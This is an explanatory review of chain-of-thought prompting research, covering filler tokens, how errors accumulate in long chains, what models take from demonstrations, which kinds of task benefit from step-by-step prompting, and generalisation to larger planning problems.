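Prystawski and colleagues proved a simple version of this idea. They considered a row of variables, each depending on the one before, and a learner that sees only neighbouring pairs. The training objective pulls every estimate towards a uniform guess. For two variables that never appear together, nothing counters this pull, so the direct estimate is uniform. An estimate that goes through the variables in between mixes the uniform guess with the true probability, so it is less biased. Real transformers behave a little differently, because for unfamiliar pairs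 they tend to rely on how common each value is overall. The theorem does not explain this.

Their experiment used artificial worlds of 100 yes-or-no variables, connected at random so that some strongly influenced others. For each of ten worlds, they trained a small version of GPT-2, an older OpenAI model, on a million samples. Each sample listed the values of a few variables close to one another in the network of influences, much as a web page covers a few related topics. The researchers also chose 25 pairs of strongly related variables in each world and never included both members of a pair in the same sample. They then gave the model one member of a pair and asked for the probability of the other.

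They compared four ways of answering:

- The model gave the probability at once.
- It first generated values for the variables that connect the pair.
- It first generated whatever variables it liked.
- It first generated values for irrelevant variables.

The second and third methods were about equally accurate, and both were clearly more accurate than a direct answer, so the model could find useful steps by itself. Writing out irrelevant variables did not help. The researchers also changed the training data. When each sample showed nearly all the variables, choosing its own steps gave the model no substantial advantage. When the samples grouped variables that had little influence on one another, the model never learned reliable links that it could chain together. For related pairs that had appeared together in local training, direct answers were already almost perfect.

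A model trained on local data that wrote out the steps also needed less training. A model trained on nearly everything, including the test pairs, needed more than three times as much training to reach the same accuracy when answering directly.

This account fits the zero-shot form of chain-of-thought prompting best, as Prystawski and colleagues acknowledge, because their models had no worked examples to imitate. The worlds in their experiments are also much simpler than language. Still, the account covers a case that the circuit theorems leave out. A model with dozens of layers has ample depth for a two-step question, but its training may never have taught it the direct connection. On this view, the benefit depends on the training data as well as the task, and a chain should add little once the question and answer have appeared together often enough in training.

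### Why dots failed in 2022 and work in some later tests

In the ablation by Wei and colleagues (2022), replacing the steps with rows of dots did not help. But in *Let's Think Dot by Dot*, Pfau, Merrill and Bowman (2024) trained a small transformer that used dots to solve a problem it failed without them.

The problem, called 3SUM, is to determine whether any three strings in a list of short digit strings add up to zero in every position, ignoring tens. The strings 10, 73 and 27 qualify because their first digits and their second digits each add up to 10. With 12 strings of three digits each, a four-layer model scored 100% with dots before the answer and 66% without, which was close to chance for this data.

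Dots work here because the problem splits into parts that do not depend on one another. One layer can use each dot to add up a different pair of strings. The next layer can check, at every dot at once, whether some third string completes the sum. Attention at the answer token then picks out any dot where the check succeeded.

The model did not easily learn to use the dots. Half of its training examples had written-out pair sums in place of the dots. When Pfau and colleagues trained on dots alone, the model did no better than with no dots. They also tried chains in which later steps depended on earlier ones, and in eight of nine runs the model failed to apply what it had learned from these chains to dots.

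The two findings are compatible because dots add width and written steps add depth. A dot gives every layer another position at which to compute, but the researchers fix its content in advance, so it cannot carry a result from the last layer back to the first. Pfau and colleagues note that a transformer with polynomially many dots still cannot solve anything outside TC0. Dots more likely failed for Wei and colleagues because the models of 2022 had not learned to use them. Li and colleagues say their theory explains the failure, but that seems too quick, since the theorems do not rule out solving problems as short as those in GSM8K in one pass.

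Later models do benefit from filler without special training. In *Recent LLMs can use filler tokens or problem repeats*, Claude Opus 4.5 had to answer fairly easy competition problems with no reasoning, and filler raised its score from 45% to 51%. Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks (2026), in *Reading Between the Dots*, found larger gains on some tasks with two open-weight models, DeepSeek V3 and Kimi K2. One task gives a set of equations, such as ab = 51 and da = 2ab − 21, and asks for 3da − 79. The model has to compute 102, 81, 243 and finally 164. Filler raised DeepSeek V3's score from 31% to 61% and Kimi K2's from 18% to 36%. A third large model, Qwen 3 480B, gained slightly on a spelling task and nothing on addition.

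Brauer and colleagues then examined DeepSeek V3 with the "logit lens", a technique that translates the numbers at a given layer into the tokens they most resemble. With neither dots nor written steps, the intermediate values appeared in order at successively higher layers, all at the point where the model had to answer. With 25 dots, they appeared in the same order of layers but were spread across the dots. When the model wrote its steps, each value appeared just before the model wrote it. This is good evidence that dots spread the work of a single pass over more positions, while written steps divide the work between several passes.

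They also checked whether the model used what it had stored. On a task that adds a number to a remembered fact, such as Mozart's age at death, they copied the network's stored state for the dots from one question into another. With 100 dots, the model gave the answer to the question the state came from 13% of the time, and that answer became much more likely in general. On a related task that adds two remembered facts, when the model answered wrongly, its stored state for the dots usually contained both facts but not their sum. Writing out a step makes it easier for the model to combine the facts.

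### How errors build up in a long chain

When steps are serial, one wrong step can make later steps wrong, because each relies on the ones before it. If a model gets each step right with probability p, independently of the others, it gets all n steps right with probability pⁿ. At 98% per step, a chain of 20 steps is entirely correct 0.98²⁰ ≈ 67% of the time.

| Accuracy per step | 5 steps | 20 steps | 50 steps |
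|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 77% | 36% | 8% |
| 98% | 90% | 67% | 36% |
| 99% | 95% | 82% | 61% |
| 99.9% | 99.5% | 98% | 95% |

The final answer can be right more often than the whole chain is. In the coin puzzle, two mistakes about the state of the coin cancel out, so a chain of 20 steps, each with a 98% chance of being right, gives the right final state about 72% of the time. In most problems, mistakes rarely cancel like this.

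Assuming that errors at each step are independent can also overestimate accuracy on longer problems. He and colleagues described their problem of 60 arrangements in words, as an object turning from one orientation to another, and gave it to Qwen3-32B. With its full chain, the model solved 62% of problems with four turns and 29% with eight. If the error rate per turn were constant, 62% at four turns would mean about 38% at eight and 24% at twelve. The model solved at most 7.5% at twelve turns, possibly because the prompt lists the effect of every turn on every orientation, so a longer problem also makes each lookup harder.

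Taking fewer, larger steps does not always work. When He and colleagues trained small models to write only every second running result, or fewer, accuracy stayed at chance. The problem seems to be learning as much as capacity, because four-layer models that wrote no chain at all could track about 30 moves.

A model can also try to correct its mistakes. In *Structure Enables Effective Self-Localization of Errors in LLMs* (2026), the model writes one step per paragraph, flags a step as faulty by its number and writes a replacement. If a model that gets each step right 98% of the time caught and corrected half of its errors as they occurred, its chance of getting through 20 steps would rise from 67% to 82%. If it caught and corrected nine in ten, the chance would be 96%.

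## What do models take from the demonstrations, and do current models still need them?

A worked demonstration could give a model the skill to solve a problem, for example by turning a story about bread rolls into the right sums. It could also give the model a cue to write steps before it answers, or a format for the answer, such as "The answer is 11".

In 2022, demonstrations seem to have helped with arithmetic mainly by cueing models to write steps and showing them the format, because the models had already learned most of the skill in training. Current models usually write steps without a cue, and on mathematics problems demonstrations now do little except set the format. Demonstrations can make reasoning models less accurate, but they still help a great deal with at least one unfamiliar task when the model has to answer immediately.

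### Demonstrations with wrong labels

Putting mistakes in demonstrations can help show whether a model learns a skill from them. In *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations*, Min, Lyu and colleagues (2022) did this with demonstrations that had no written steps. They used 26 sets of classification and multiple-choice questions, on tasks such as judging the sentiment of a text. Each prompt normally contained 16 solved examples, and the researchers replaced the correct answers with random choices from the possible answers. Scores fell by only 0 to 5 points for nearly all of the models, the largest of which was GPT-3.

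Other changes lowered scores more. Replacing the example texts with unrelated sentences usually lowered them by 3 to 16 points. Replacing the labels with random English words lowered them by 5 to 16 points when the model had to predict the label from the text. The models evidently took the kind of text and the set of allowed answers from the demonstrations. They must have learned in training to tell a positive review from a negative one.

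One exception was GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model, which lost nearly 10 points on classification when every label was wrong. Classification is also an easy case, because a model that already understands sentiment needs only a hint about the task. A model can learn more from demonstrations when the problem has several steps.

### Invalid steps

In *Towards Understanding Chain-of-Thought Prompting*, Wang, Min and colleagues (2022) rewrote the steps in Wei and colleagues' arithmetic demonstrations so that they no longer made sense. In one problem, Leah has 32 chocolates, her sister has 42, and they eat 35. The valid chain adds 32 and 42 to get 74, then subtracts 35 to get 39. The invalid chain subtracts 32 from 42 to get the 10 more chocolates that the sister has, adds 35 to get 45, then subtracts an unexplained 6 and still ends with the correct answer, 39.

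The researchers also damaged the demonstrations in two other ways. In one, they scrambled the order of the numbers and the sentences, so that a chain might use a total before working it out. In the other, they replaced the chain with one about a different problem, such as how many inches Patricia needs to grow her hair. The table gives the percentage of correct answers on 800 GSM8K problems. The two "davinci" models are versions of GPT-3, and Flan-PaLM is a version of PaLM trained further on data that included step-by-step solutions to similar problems.

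| Demonstrations | text-davinci-002 | text-davinci-003 | PaLM | Flan-PaLM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers only | 15.4 | 15.2 | 15.0 | 21.8 |
| Valid steps | 48.5 | 54.5 | 37.0 | 63.8 |
| Invalid steps | 39.5 | 51.5 | 31.8 | 64.4 |
| Scrambled steps | 23.1 | 31.0 | 24.1 | 64.2 |
| Steps about another problem | 11.0 | 16.2 | 16.4 | 64.5 |

The models did not copy the bad reasoning. When text-davinci-002 reached the right answer after invalid demonstrations, its own steps were almost always sound. This is the study's best evidence that the reasoning skill came from training, because the prompt contained no sound reasoning to imitate.

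Valid reasoning in the demonstrations helped text-davinci-002, though less than most people would have guessed. Invalid steps preserved about 73% of the gain over direct prompting. Wang, Min and colleagues report that invalid steps achieve over 80–90% of the performance of valid ones, but that figure understates the loss because the model already scored 15.4% with no steps. They also argue that there is probably no systematic difference between the two prompts, because the invalid prompt was the one that succeeded in 62 of the 196 problems where only one did. But the valid prompt succeeded in the other 134, and that split is far too uneven to be chance.

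Relevance looks more important in the table. After demonstrations whose steps were about other problems, text-davinci-002 did worse than with no steps, and 15 of the 20 responses that the researchers read drifted to unrelated topics such as cats and dogs. But the irrelevant chains also used different numbers, so the one for the chocolate problem ended with 21 instead of 39. When the researchers changed only the words and kept the right numbers and answer, the model scored 32.8%, more than twice its score with direct prompting.

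Flan-PaLM scored about 64% however the researchers changed the steps in the demonstrations. It had already been trained on step-by-step solutions, so the demonstrations apparently only had to show that it should write one. Most current models have had similar training, so Flan-PaLM is probably the best guide to their behavior among the models in the table.

### Which parts of a chain matter?

Madaan and Yazdanbakhsh (2022), in *Text and Patterns*, changed one part of the demonstrations at a time. Their main experiments used PaLM with 62 billion parameters. The table shows the model's percentage of correct answers on GSM8K and on a test of whether sentences about sport, such as "Jamal Murray was perfect from the line," are plausible. In the sport test, the chain of thought names the player's sport, then the sport the activity belongs to.

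| Change to the demonstrations | GSM8K | Sport |
|---|---|---|
| Answers only | 10.1 | 71.1 |
| Normal chain of thought | 27.4 | 93.7 |
| Placeholders instead of numbers or activities | 25.7 | 92.1 |
| Wrong sums, or the wrong sport | 24.4 | 46.0 |
| Unusual word order | 23.2 | 68.3 |
| People and things that don't match the question | 16.6 | 69.2 |
| Only the equation, or only the bare comparison | 10.0 | 74.1 |

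The numbers in the arithmetic demonstrations hardly mattered. The model did nearly as well when symbols replaced them, so that Shawn started with α toys and received β more from each parent. Mistakes such as 5 + 3 = 7 lowered its score by only three points. But demonstrations with only equations did not help, as Wei and colleagues had found with LaMDA on the same problems. When asked how many legs 5 dogs, 2 cats and 10 birds have, the model wrote 5 + 2 + 10 = 17 after equation-only demonstrations. After normal demonstrations, it first wrote that dogs and cats have four legs each and birds have two, then reached 48. Writing in sentences seems to have led the model to bring in facts that the question left out.

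In the sport test, by contrast, accuracy fell to 46% when the demonstrations named the wrong sport. That is below the 50% expected from guessing and far below the score with answers only. Madaan and Yazdanbakhsh suggest that the wrong facts confused the model about the task. The task consists only of checking whether two sports match, and the corrupted examples broke that link. So the claim that models ignore the content of demonstrations is too strong even for the models of 2022. PaLM was able to disregard a wrong sum because it could already add, but it seems to have relied on the examples to learn what "plausible" meant in this test.

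In *Contrastive Chain-of-Thought Prompting*, Chia, Chen and colleagues (2023) improved GPT-3.5-Turbo's accuracy by adding wrong explanations to the demonstrations. Each of the four demonstrations gave a correct explanation followed by one labelled as wrong. A program made the wrong explanations by shuffling the numbers or names in the correct ones. Accuracy on 500 GSM8K problems rose from 69.2% with an ordinary chain of thought to 79.0%.

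"Contrastive Chain-of-Thought Prompting" proposes that wrong explanations in the demonstrations teach the model which mistakes to avoid, but its preliminary tests give some reason to doubt this. The type of wrong explanation that helped most on GSM8K, with 80.2% accuracy, was one that discusses Patricia's hair when the question is about chocolates. A model would rarely make that mistake on its own, so a warning against it should help little. Perhaps the contrast led the model to write its explanations more carefully.

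### How a scoring fault made demonstrations look useful

In 2022, eight demonstrations raised GPT-3's score on GSM8K somewhat more than the "step by step" sentence alone did. Cheng, Pan and colleagues asked whether newer models still get this extra benefit from demonstrations in *Revisiting Chain-of-Thought Prompting* (2025).

They first found a fault in the scoring. Popular testing software, including OpenCompass, took the last number in a response as the model's answer to a GSM8K problem. But the zero-shot prompt included an instruction to put the answer in a box, written as \boxed{} in mathematical typesetting. Suppose a model boxes 17 as the answer to the baker's problem and then adds that the baker started with 24 rolls. The software would take 24 as the answer and mark it wrong. Models given demonstrations usually ended with "The answer is 17", so the software scored them correctly.

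With the faulty scoring, eight demonstrations generally beat none. When Cheng and colleagues fixed the scoring program to read the boxed number, the zero-shot scores rose above all the others, so the apparent advantage of the demonstrations had come from their format.

A masking experiment that kept the original scoring confirmed this. It replaced the questions in the demonstrations with "xxx", then the questions and the working, and finally everything, including the phrase "So the answer is". Accuracy fell at each stage until it matched the score without demonstrations, though the phrase alone still helped. Because the scoring looked only at the last number, the decline mostly measures how often the answer appeared where the program expected it.

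Cheng and colleagues then used the corrected scoring to test whether demonstrations helped with anything beyond format. Every prompt, with or without demonstrations, included an instruction to reason step by step. The researchers tried seven methods of choosing eight demonstrations for each question, such as picking the most similar problems or the ones with the longest solutions. On GSM8K and on MATH, a set of harder competition problems, the newer models did about as well with demonstrations as without them, or worse. The few improvements were tiny, some around 0.2 points.

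Older and weaker models did benefit from demonstrations. LLaMA2-7B and Qwen-7B, both released in 2023, gained significantly even with the corrected scoring. So did LLaMA3.2-1B, a newer but very small model, though Qwen2.5-1.5B, which is not much larger, did not. The 2022 and 2025 results are therefore compatible. Cheng and colleagues suggest that newer models were trained on so much step-by-step reasoning that they no longer need examples of it in the prompt.

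Better demonstrations helped only slightly. Solutions written by DeepSeek-R1 or Qwen2.5-Max, a stronger model, generally worked better than the standard eight examples. Six solutions from Qwen2.5-Max even took Qwen2.5-72B slightly past its zero-shot score on MATH. But replacing half the tokens in the demonstrations with "XXX" did little harm to Qwen2.5-72B's performance, so it cannot have depended much on their content.

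Giving LLaMA3.1-8B eight demonstrations changed which GSM8K problems it got wrong but barely changed how many. It missed 91 problems both with and without demonstrations, 92 only without them, and 91 only with them. The demonstrations therefore changed whether the model succeeded on 183 of the 1,319 problems, about one in seven. This complicates the researchers' conclusion that strong models tend to ignore demonstrations.

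### Reasoning models can do worse with examples

Reasoning models write far longer chains than the 2022 demonstrations, so short examples might limit their performance. Wang, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *From Harm to Help*, tested this by using long solutions from DeepSeek-R1 as demonstrations. For each question, they searched a collection of 114,000 examples for the closest matches. They tested five reasoning models with up to 32 billion parameters on the AIME 2025 mathematics competition and on GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 difficult multiple-choice science questions.

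All five models did worse on both AIME and GPQA when given demonstrations. On AIME, a single demonstration lowered accuracy by roughly 6 to 16%, and three lowered it by as much as 35%. On GPQA, three demonstrations lowered it by 4 to 8%. Two of the models had been trained on DeepSeek-R1's solutions, so an unfamiliar style cannot explain why they did worse.

Wang, Liang and colleagues blame two kinds of mistake. In the first, the model mistakes a similar problem for the same one and copies its steps. In the second, it fails to adapt a useful method. For instance, one demonstration dealt with a rule against neighbouring pairs by listing every pair. The new question was about choosing chairs so that nobody sits between two other people, which rules out three in a row, but the model ruled out any two people sitting together.

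Their example of copying is less convincing. The question asks about eight-digit numbers that use each of the digits 1 to 8 once and are divisible by 22. The model took from its demonstration the idea that two groups of four digits should each add up to 18. This step is correct, although the researchers count it as a mistake and the model may have reached it for a bad reason. The eight digits add up to 36, and such a number is divisible by 11 only if the digits in odd positions and those in even positions both add up to 18.

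In Insight-to-Solve, a proposed remedy, the model first compares the example question with the new one. It then reads the example's solution and writes down which techniques should carry over. Finally, it solves the new problem with that advice but without the example's solution. An extended version adds rounds in which the model criticises and revises its reasoning.

The table gives the percentage of correct answers on AIME 2025, averaged over five runs. The last two columns show the result of taking the most common answer from 3 or 32 attempts without demonstrations.

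| Model | No demonstrations | Insight-to-Solve | With revision | Vote of 3 | Vote of 32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 42.0 | 48.0 | 51.3 | 46.7 | 52.0 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 50.0 | 54.0 | 60.0 | 51.3 | 62.0 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 36.0 | 41.3 | 42.7 | 39.3 | 44.7 |

The method clearly beats a single attempt, but even the basic version uses each question in three calls, so a vote over three answers is a fairer comparison. The method leads that vote by 1.3 to 2.7 points on AIME 2025, or two to four more correct answers out of 150 (30 problems over five runs). The version with revision loses to a vote over 32 answers on AIME for all three models, although it beats that vote on GPQA for two of them. Much of the improvement may therefore come from the extra computation, and it is not clear how much the demonstrations add.

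Developers had already become wary of demonstrations. According to Wang, Liang and colleagues, DeepSeek evaluated R1 without the usual few-shot prompts, concerned that they could lower its scores. OpenAI's guide to its reasoning models, which the researchers consulted in August 2025, advised users to avoid chain-of-thought prompts. That advice covers the instruction to think "step by step" as well as worked examples.

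### Is it still worth asking for steps?

Adding "Think step by step" to a prompt takes almost no effort, but it can make the model write much more. In *The Decreasing Value of Chain of Thought in Prompting*, a Wharton School report, Meincke, Mollick and colleagues (2025) measured its effect on eight models. They asked each GPQA Diamond question 25 times with that sentence and 25 times with an instruction to answer directly, so that they could measure consistency as well as average accuracy.

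Among the five models without built-in reasoning, average accuracy rose by 13.5 points for Gemini 2.0 Flash and 11.7 for Claude Sonnet 3.5. GPT-4o-mini gained 4.4 points, which was not statistically significant. Responses took 35% to 600% (about 5 to 15 seconds) longer.

Consistency, measured as the share of questions that a model answered correctly all 25 times, often got worse. It rose by 10.1 points for Sonnet 3.5 but fell by 17.2 for Gemini Pro 1.5. A model can become more accurate on average but less consistent, because rare mistakes add up over 25 attempts, as they do over the steps of a long chain. A model that answers an easy question correctly 98% of the time has a 60% chance of doing so all 25 times. Asking for steps seems to have helped with hard questions while introducing occasional mistakes on easy ones.

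The three reasoning models gained very little from the instruction. Average accuracy rose by 2.9 points for o3-mini and 3.1 for o4-mini, but fell by 3.3 for Gemini Flash 2.5. The share of questions that Gemini Flash 2.5 always got right fell by 13.1 points. Responses took 20% to 80% longer, an extra 10 to 20 seconds that the change in accuracy rarely justified.

Even for the other models, the benefit depends partly on the baseline. When Meincke and colleagues gave no instruction about how to answer, many of the models wrote out some reasoning anyway. A user who just asks the question therefore already gets part of the improvement, and the more useful advice may be not to forbid explanations. These models date from 2024 and early 2025, but Ariel and colleagues saw the same behavior in the models they tested in 2026.

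### A new task where examples help current models

The studies of mathematics don't settle whether current models can learn from demonstrations when a task is unfamiliar. *Few-Shot Demonstrations Elicit the Use of In-Context World Representations in LLMs* (Matsutani, Kojima and colleagues, 2026) tested this with a puzzle about a hidden map and found that current models can.

In the simplest version, the map is a four-by-four grid with a different fruit in each square. The model sees a list of 48 to 80 fruits, recorded along a random walk that moves one square at a time, but not the grid itself. It then sees six pairs of fruits, such as "lime" and "fig", in which the second is two squares to the right of the first. It has to name the fruit two squares to the right of a seventh fruit. Each demonstration is another complete puzzle with its answer. The fruits are in different places each time,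 so the model can't reuse an earlier answer.

The researchers tested three current closed models: GPT-6.1-Terra, Gemini-3.8-Flash and Qwen3.7-Plus. To suppress reasoning, they told the models to reply with one fruit and no explanation, limited responses to 16 tokens, and turned reasoning off, or to "low" for Gemini. Demonstrations improved performance substantially. With 32 of them, GPT-6.1-Terra answered more than 80% of the questions correctly, compared with about 6% expected from guessing among the 16 fruits.

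Some of this improvement, a large part according to Matsutani and colleagues, came from ruling out wrong answers. In this grid, the six example pairs and the fruit in the question account for 13 of the 16 squares, and none of those 13 can be the answer. A model that learns to rule them out has a one in three chance of guessing correctly. But the models also became better at choosing among the three remaining fruits, which elimination cannot explain. When the researchers shuffled the list of fruits in the final puzzle, which destroyed the map but still allowed elimination, the closed models did clearly worse.

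The researchers also looked inside smaller Qwen3 models. They trained a probe, a simple program, to tell from a model's internal numbers which fruits were neighbours. It worked equally well with and without demonstrations, so the models had built some form of the map either way. But erasing that information, compared with erasing unrelated information, harmed the predictions more when the prompt contained demonstrations. The demonstrations seem to have helped the models use a map they already had.

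Correct answers in the demonstrations mattered in this task, unlike in most of Min and colleagues' classification tests. When Matsutani and colleagues replaced them with random fruits, the Qwen3 models' accuracy dropped substantially. A model can classify film reviews despite wrong labels in the demonstrations because it learned to recognize a favorable review during training, but it hasn't learned which fruit is two squares to the right on an invisible grid.

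These demonstrations contained no written steps, so the experiment doesn't show whether few-shot chain-of-thought prompting still helps. It also doesn't show whether the same models would need examples if they could reason first. The result is most relevant to builders who turn reasoning off to save time or money. They may do better with a few dozen solved examples in the prompt, though these add tokens to every call.

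## On which tasks does step-by-step prompting help, and where does it fail?

Asking a model to reason step by step helps most with mathematics, symbolic puzzles and formal logic. It makes little difference on average to questions of common sense or general knowledge, and it lowers accuracy on a few tasks, such as recognising faces. The models of 2023 and 2024 also tended to fail when problems were larger than the worked examples in the prompt. The best models of 2026 do much better at stacking blocks, the standard example of this failure.

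### Gains by type of task

Sprague, Yin and colleagues (2024), in *To CoT or not to CoT?*, searched 4,642 papers from three 2024 machine learning and language processing conferences. They found 1,218 comparisons of chain-of-thought and direct prompting, spread across 110 papers. Chain-of-thought prompting raised scores by an average of 14.2 points on symbolic tasks such as tracking coin flips, 12.3 on mathematics and 6.9 on logic. On all other tasks, the average rose only from 56.1 to 56.8.

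A meta-analysis like this can show that a pattern holds across many laboratories, models and prompts, but its results depend on which experiments other researchers chose to run and publish. They may have tested chain-of-thought prompting mainly on tasks where they expected it to work, and favourable results are easier to publish, so the true gains could be smaller. An average effect near zero can also result from gains and losses that cancel out. Because different papers used different models, some of the difference in gains between mathematics and commonsense tasks could come from the models rather than the tasks.

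Sprague and colleagues dealt with this last problem by running the same 14 models on 20 datasets themselves. In the direct condition, they told the models to answer immediately and checked that the answers came early in the responses. The pattern held, with gains of up to 66.9 points on GSM8K and 41.6 on MATH, but little or no change on most tests of common sense and reading comprehension. On the 13 datasets that covered knowledge, common sense and informal reasoning, step-by-step prompting produced a statistically significant gain in 59 of the 182 model-dataset pairs. Of those 59 gains, 26 were on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in many academic subjects, or its harder successor, MMLU Pro.

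Even on MMLU, a broad exam, the benefit came mostly from calculation. The researchers separated questions by whether an equals sign appeared in either the question or the model's response. Those with an equals sign accounted for as much as 95% of the total gain. On the rest, direct answers were almost as accurate as answers with steps. The equals sign is a rough marker of calculation, and since it may appear only in the response, a user can't always tell beforehand which group a question will fall into.

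To solve a word problem, a model has to work out what to calculate and then calculate it. Sprague and colleagues separated the two by having models first write a plan as a short Python program. For the baker's problem, the plan could be 4 * 6 - 15 + 8. The model then answered straight from the plan, worked through it in steps, or handed it to a Python interpreter. For many models and datasets, the plan alone produced less than half the improvement. Working through it in steps helped much more, and the interpreter usually did best.

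Writing out steps mainly helps a model carry out a calculation and keep track of it, which ordinary software does more reliably. This would explain the weak results on common sense. One question in CommonsenseQA asks where on a river you could catch water in an upright cup. The answer, a waterfall, requires no calculation, and writing steps can't supply a fact the model never learned.

### Nine ways of asking for steps

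The wording of the request made only a slight difference in Sprague and colleagues' tests. Hebenstreit and colleagues (2024), in *A comparison of chain-of-thought reasoning strategies across datasets and models*, had run a smaller test of wording in early 2023. They compared a plain question with nine requests for reasoning, all without demonstrations. These included requests for the model to rephrase the question first, to criticise its own answer, and to write a dialogue between a professor and a student. Six models answered 198 multiple-choice questions on common sense, science and medicine.

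The study scored answers on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. GPT-4 scored 0.71 with the plain question and 0.83 with the best request, which was to go step by step and make sure its answer was right. Averaged over all six models, the plain question scored 0.49, while the nine requests ranged from 0.47 for the dialogue to 0.54 for rephrasing. The margins of error for the plain question and the best request overlap slightly, both for GPT-4 and for the average. Picking the best of nine requests after seeing the scores also exaggerates its benefit.

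Hebenstreit and colleagues conclude that the gains are robust across models and datasets, but that seems stronger than the averages support. The evidence for GPT-4's improvement is stronger, since all nine requests for reasoning scored higher than the plain question. The improvement may be an underestimate, because the model could also write out some reasoning when given the plain question. However, no wording was best on every dataset. "Let's think step by step" raised the average score on StrategyQA from 0.24 to 0.46 but lowered it on elementary science from 0.84 to 0.79.

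### Tasks where steps lower accuracy

Averaging results over existing tests is a poor way to find tasks where step-by-step prompting does harm. In *Mind Your Step (by Step)*, Liu, Geng and colleagues (2025) looked for such tasks in psychology, which has documented cases where people do worse after putting their thoughts into words. They predicted that step-by-step prompting would hurt a model if deliberation hurts people on the same task and the reason also applies to the model. Three tasks seemed to meet both conditions.

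- **Artificial grammar.** The model sees 15 strings of letters that follow hidden rules and judges whether a new string follows them too. People can often sense such patterns without being able to state them, and trying to state them can make their judgements worse.
- **Faces.** The model sees a face and picks the same person from five pictures. All the people fit the same description, down to eye colour and hair type. Describing a face draws people's attention to separate features, when recognition depends more on how the features fit together.
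- **Rules with exceptions.** The model sorts ten vehicles into two groups, learns the right answers, and goes through the list again until it makes no mistakes or has tried 15 times. One feature predicts the group 80% of the time, but each vehicle's unique colour identifies it exactly. People who explain their choices tend to hold on to the imperfect rule.

The table shows results for the three models that did all three tasks, first with direct prompting and then with a chain of thought. In the last column, a higher number is worse.

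| Model | Grammar, % correct | Faces, % correct | Vehicles, average passes needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 87.5 → 64.4 | 64.0 → 51.2 | 2.9 → 12.5 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 70.7 → 62.7 | 44.0 → 29.6 | 2.4 → 5.5 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 65.9 → 67.7 | 97.8 → 94.8 | 2.3 → 6.4 |

The failure is clearest in the vehicle task. After one pass, the prompt contained the right answer for every colour, so a model only had to look it up. GPT-4o did this when it answered directly, and usually had a perfect round by its second or third attempt. When it reasoned first, it levelled off at about eight in ten vehicles classified correctly, roughly what it would score by following the 80% rule alone.

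The study's most quoted figure is a 36.3-point drop on the grammar task, from 94.0% for GPT-4o to 57.7% for o1-preview, an early reasoning model. These are different models, so reasoning may not account for all of the difference. GPT-4o's own 23-point drop with step-by-step prompting is better evidence because the model stays the same.

Liu and colleagues also chose three tasks on which thinking makes people do worse, but for reasons the researchers did not expect to apply to models. The results were mixed. Explaining how two contradictory statements could both be true makes people worse at noticing the contradiction. On one set of these problems, step-by-step prompting raised GPT-4o's accuracy from 53.2%, which is close to guessing, to 93.9%, but lowered Gemini 1.5 Pro's from 73.2% to 68.2%. It made no significant difference on a puzzle about tilting glasses of water. Most models did as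 well or better with step-by-step prompting when choosing the best of four apartments from a long list of features, probably because they could reread the list instead of having to remember it.

The psychological approach found more and larger failures than the general literature. Liu and colleagues compared their 50 results with 378 from Sprague and colleagues, and the difference was far too large to be chance. Still, people's weaknesses are only a rough guide to a model's, and researchers have to judge in advance whether the reason people fail at a task also applies to the model.

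Newer models also have this problem. *BrainBench* (2026), a test of common sense, found that extended thinking helped with questions about what a speaker means, where a literal first reading is often wrong. It hurt on some questions about everyday physics and some that play on the scope of a word, because the model could reason its way from a correct first answer to a wrong one. *To Think or Not To Think, That is The Question* (2026) found that reasoning models failed more often on questions about other people's beliefs when they thought for longer. Models may think longer because a question is hard, but limiting the number of thinking tokens reduced the failures, so length seems to be part of the cause. This fits the Wharton report's finding that asking for steps can introduce occasional mistakes on easy questions.

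### Problems larger than the demonstrations

If demonstrations teach a model a method, it should be able to apply that method to a bigger problem of the same kind. Stechly, Valmeekam and Kambhampati tested this in *Chain of Thoughtlessness?* (2024) with Blocksworld, a standard planning puzzle in which a planner moves blocks one at a time to form the required stacks. In the simplest version, every block starts on the table and the goal is a single stack, so the planner only has to find the bottom block and add the others in the order given.

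The researchers wrote demonstrations that ranged from general to narrow. The most general explained why each move was legal. Another set showed how to solve any Blocksworld problem by putting every block on the table and then building the goal from the bottom up. The narrowest showed only how to build one stack from blocks already on the table. The results table gives the percentage of 261 single-stack problems that each model solved.

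| Prompt | GPT-4 | GPT-4-Turbo | Claude 3 Opus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question only | 3.8 | 19.1 | 10.0 |
| "Let's think step by step" | 5.0 | 21.0 | 10.3 |
| Demonstrations explaining each legal move | 6.9 | 15.3 | 4.6 |
| Demonstrations of the method for any problem | 51.3 | 37.1 | 37.1 |
| Demonstrations of building one stack | 59.3 | 40.6 | 24.5 |

The demonstrations used stacks of two or three blocks, while the test problems used up to 20. Accuracy fell steeply with every prompt as the stacks grew. Stechly and colleagues conclude that the models matched patterns and did not learn a procedure, and the drop in accuracy supports this. They also claim that only the narrowest prompt came close to the best result, but this fits the table less well. The prompt that gave a method for any problem did nearly as well as the narrowest one with GPT-4 and GPT-4-Turbo, and better with Claude 3 Opus.

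GPT-4-Turbo showed the same decline when the researchers added words to the last-letter puzzle. Its answers still tended to contain the right letters, but in the wrong order or number. Coin flips were the exception, as accuracy with Wei and colleagues' demonstrations stayed above 90% until the problems reached 31 steps.

A longer chain has more steps where a model can make a mistake, but Stechly and colleagues argue that accumulating errors don't explain these failures, at least in arithmetic. They built long expressions in which every operation involved single digits, such as 3/(9 − (5 + 1)). The models did all 118 possible operations perfectly when given them one at a time, but still failed on long expressions. However, solving a long expression also requires finding the innermost bracket and copying the rest correctly. The test did not measure those skills, so errors could have accumulated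 there.

Newer models are much better at planning. In *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025) tested models without tools on 360 new problems of eight kinds, including 45 Blocksworld problems with up to 477 blocks. Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 245 of the 360 problems, including 34 of the Blocksworld problems. The best specialised planning program solved 234, including 29 of the Blocksworld problems. GPT-5 solved 205 of the 360, GPT-4.1 solved 20 and GPT-3.5 solved none. In *SafeGen-LLM* (2026), GPT-5.2 solved all 48 of a set of Blocksworld problems chosen to be hard for conventional planners. Fast Downward, a planning program that had solved every problem in Stechly and colleagues' tests, ran out of time on 35 of them.

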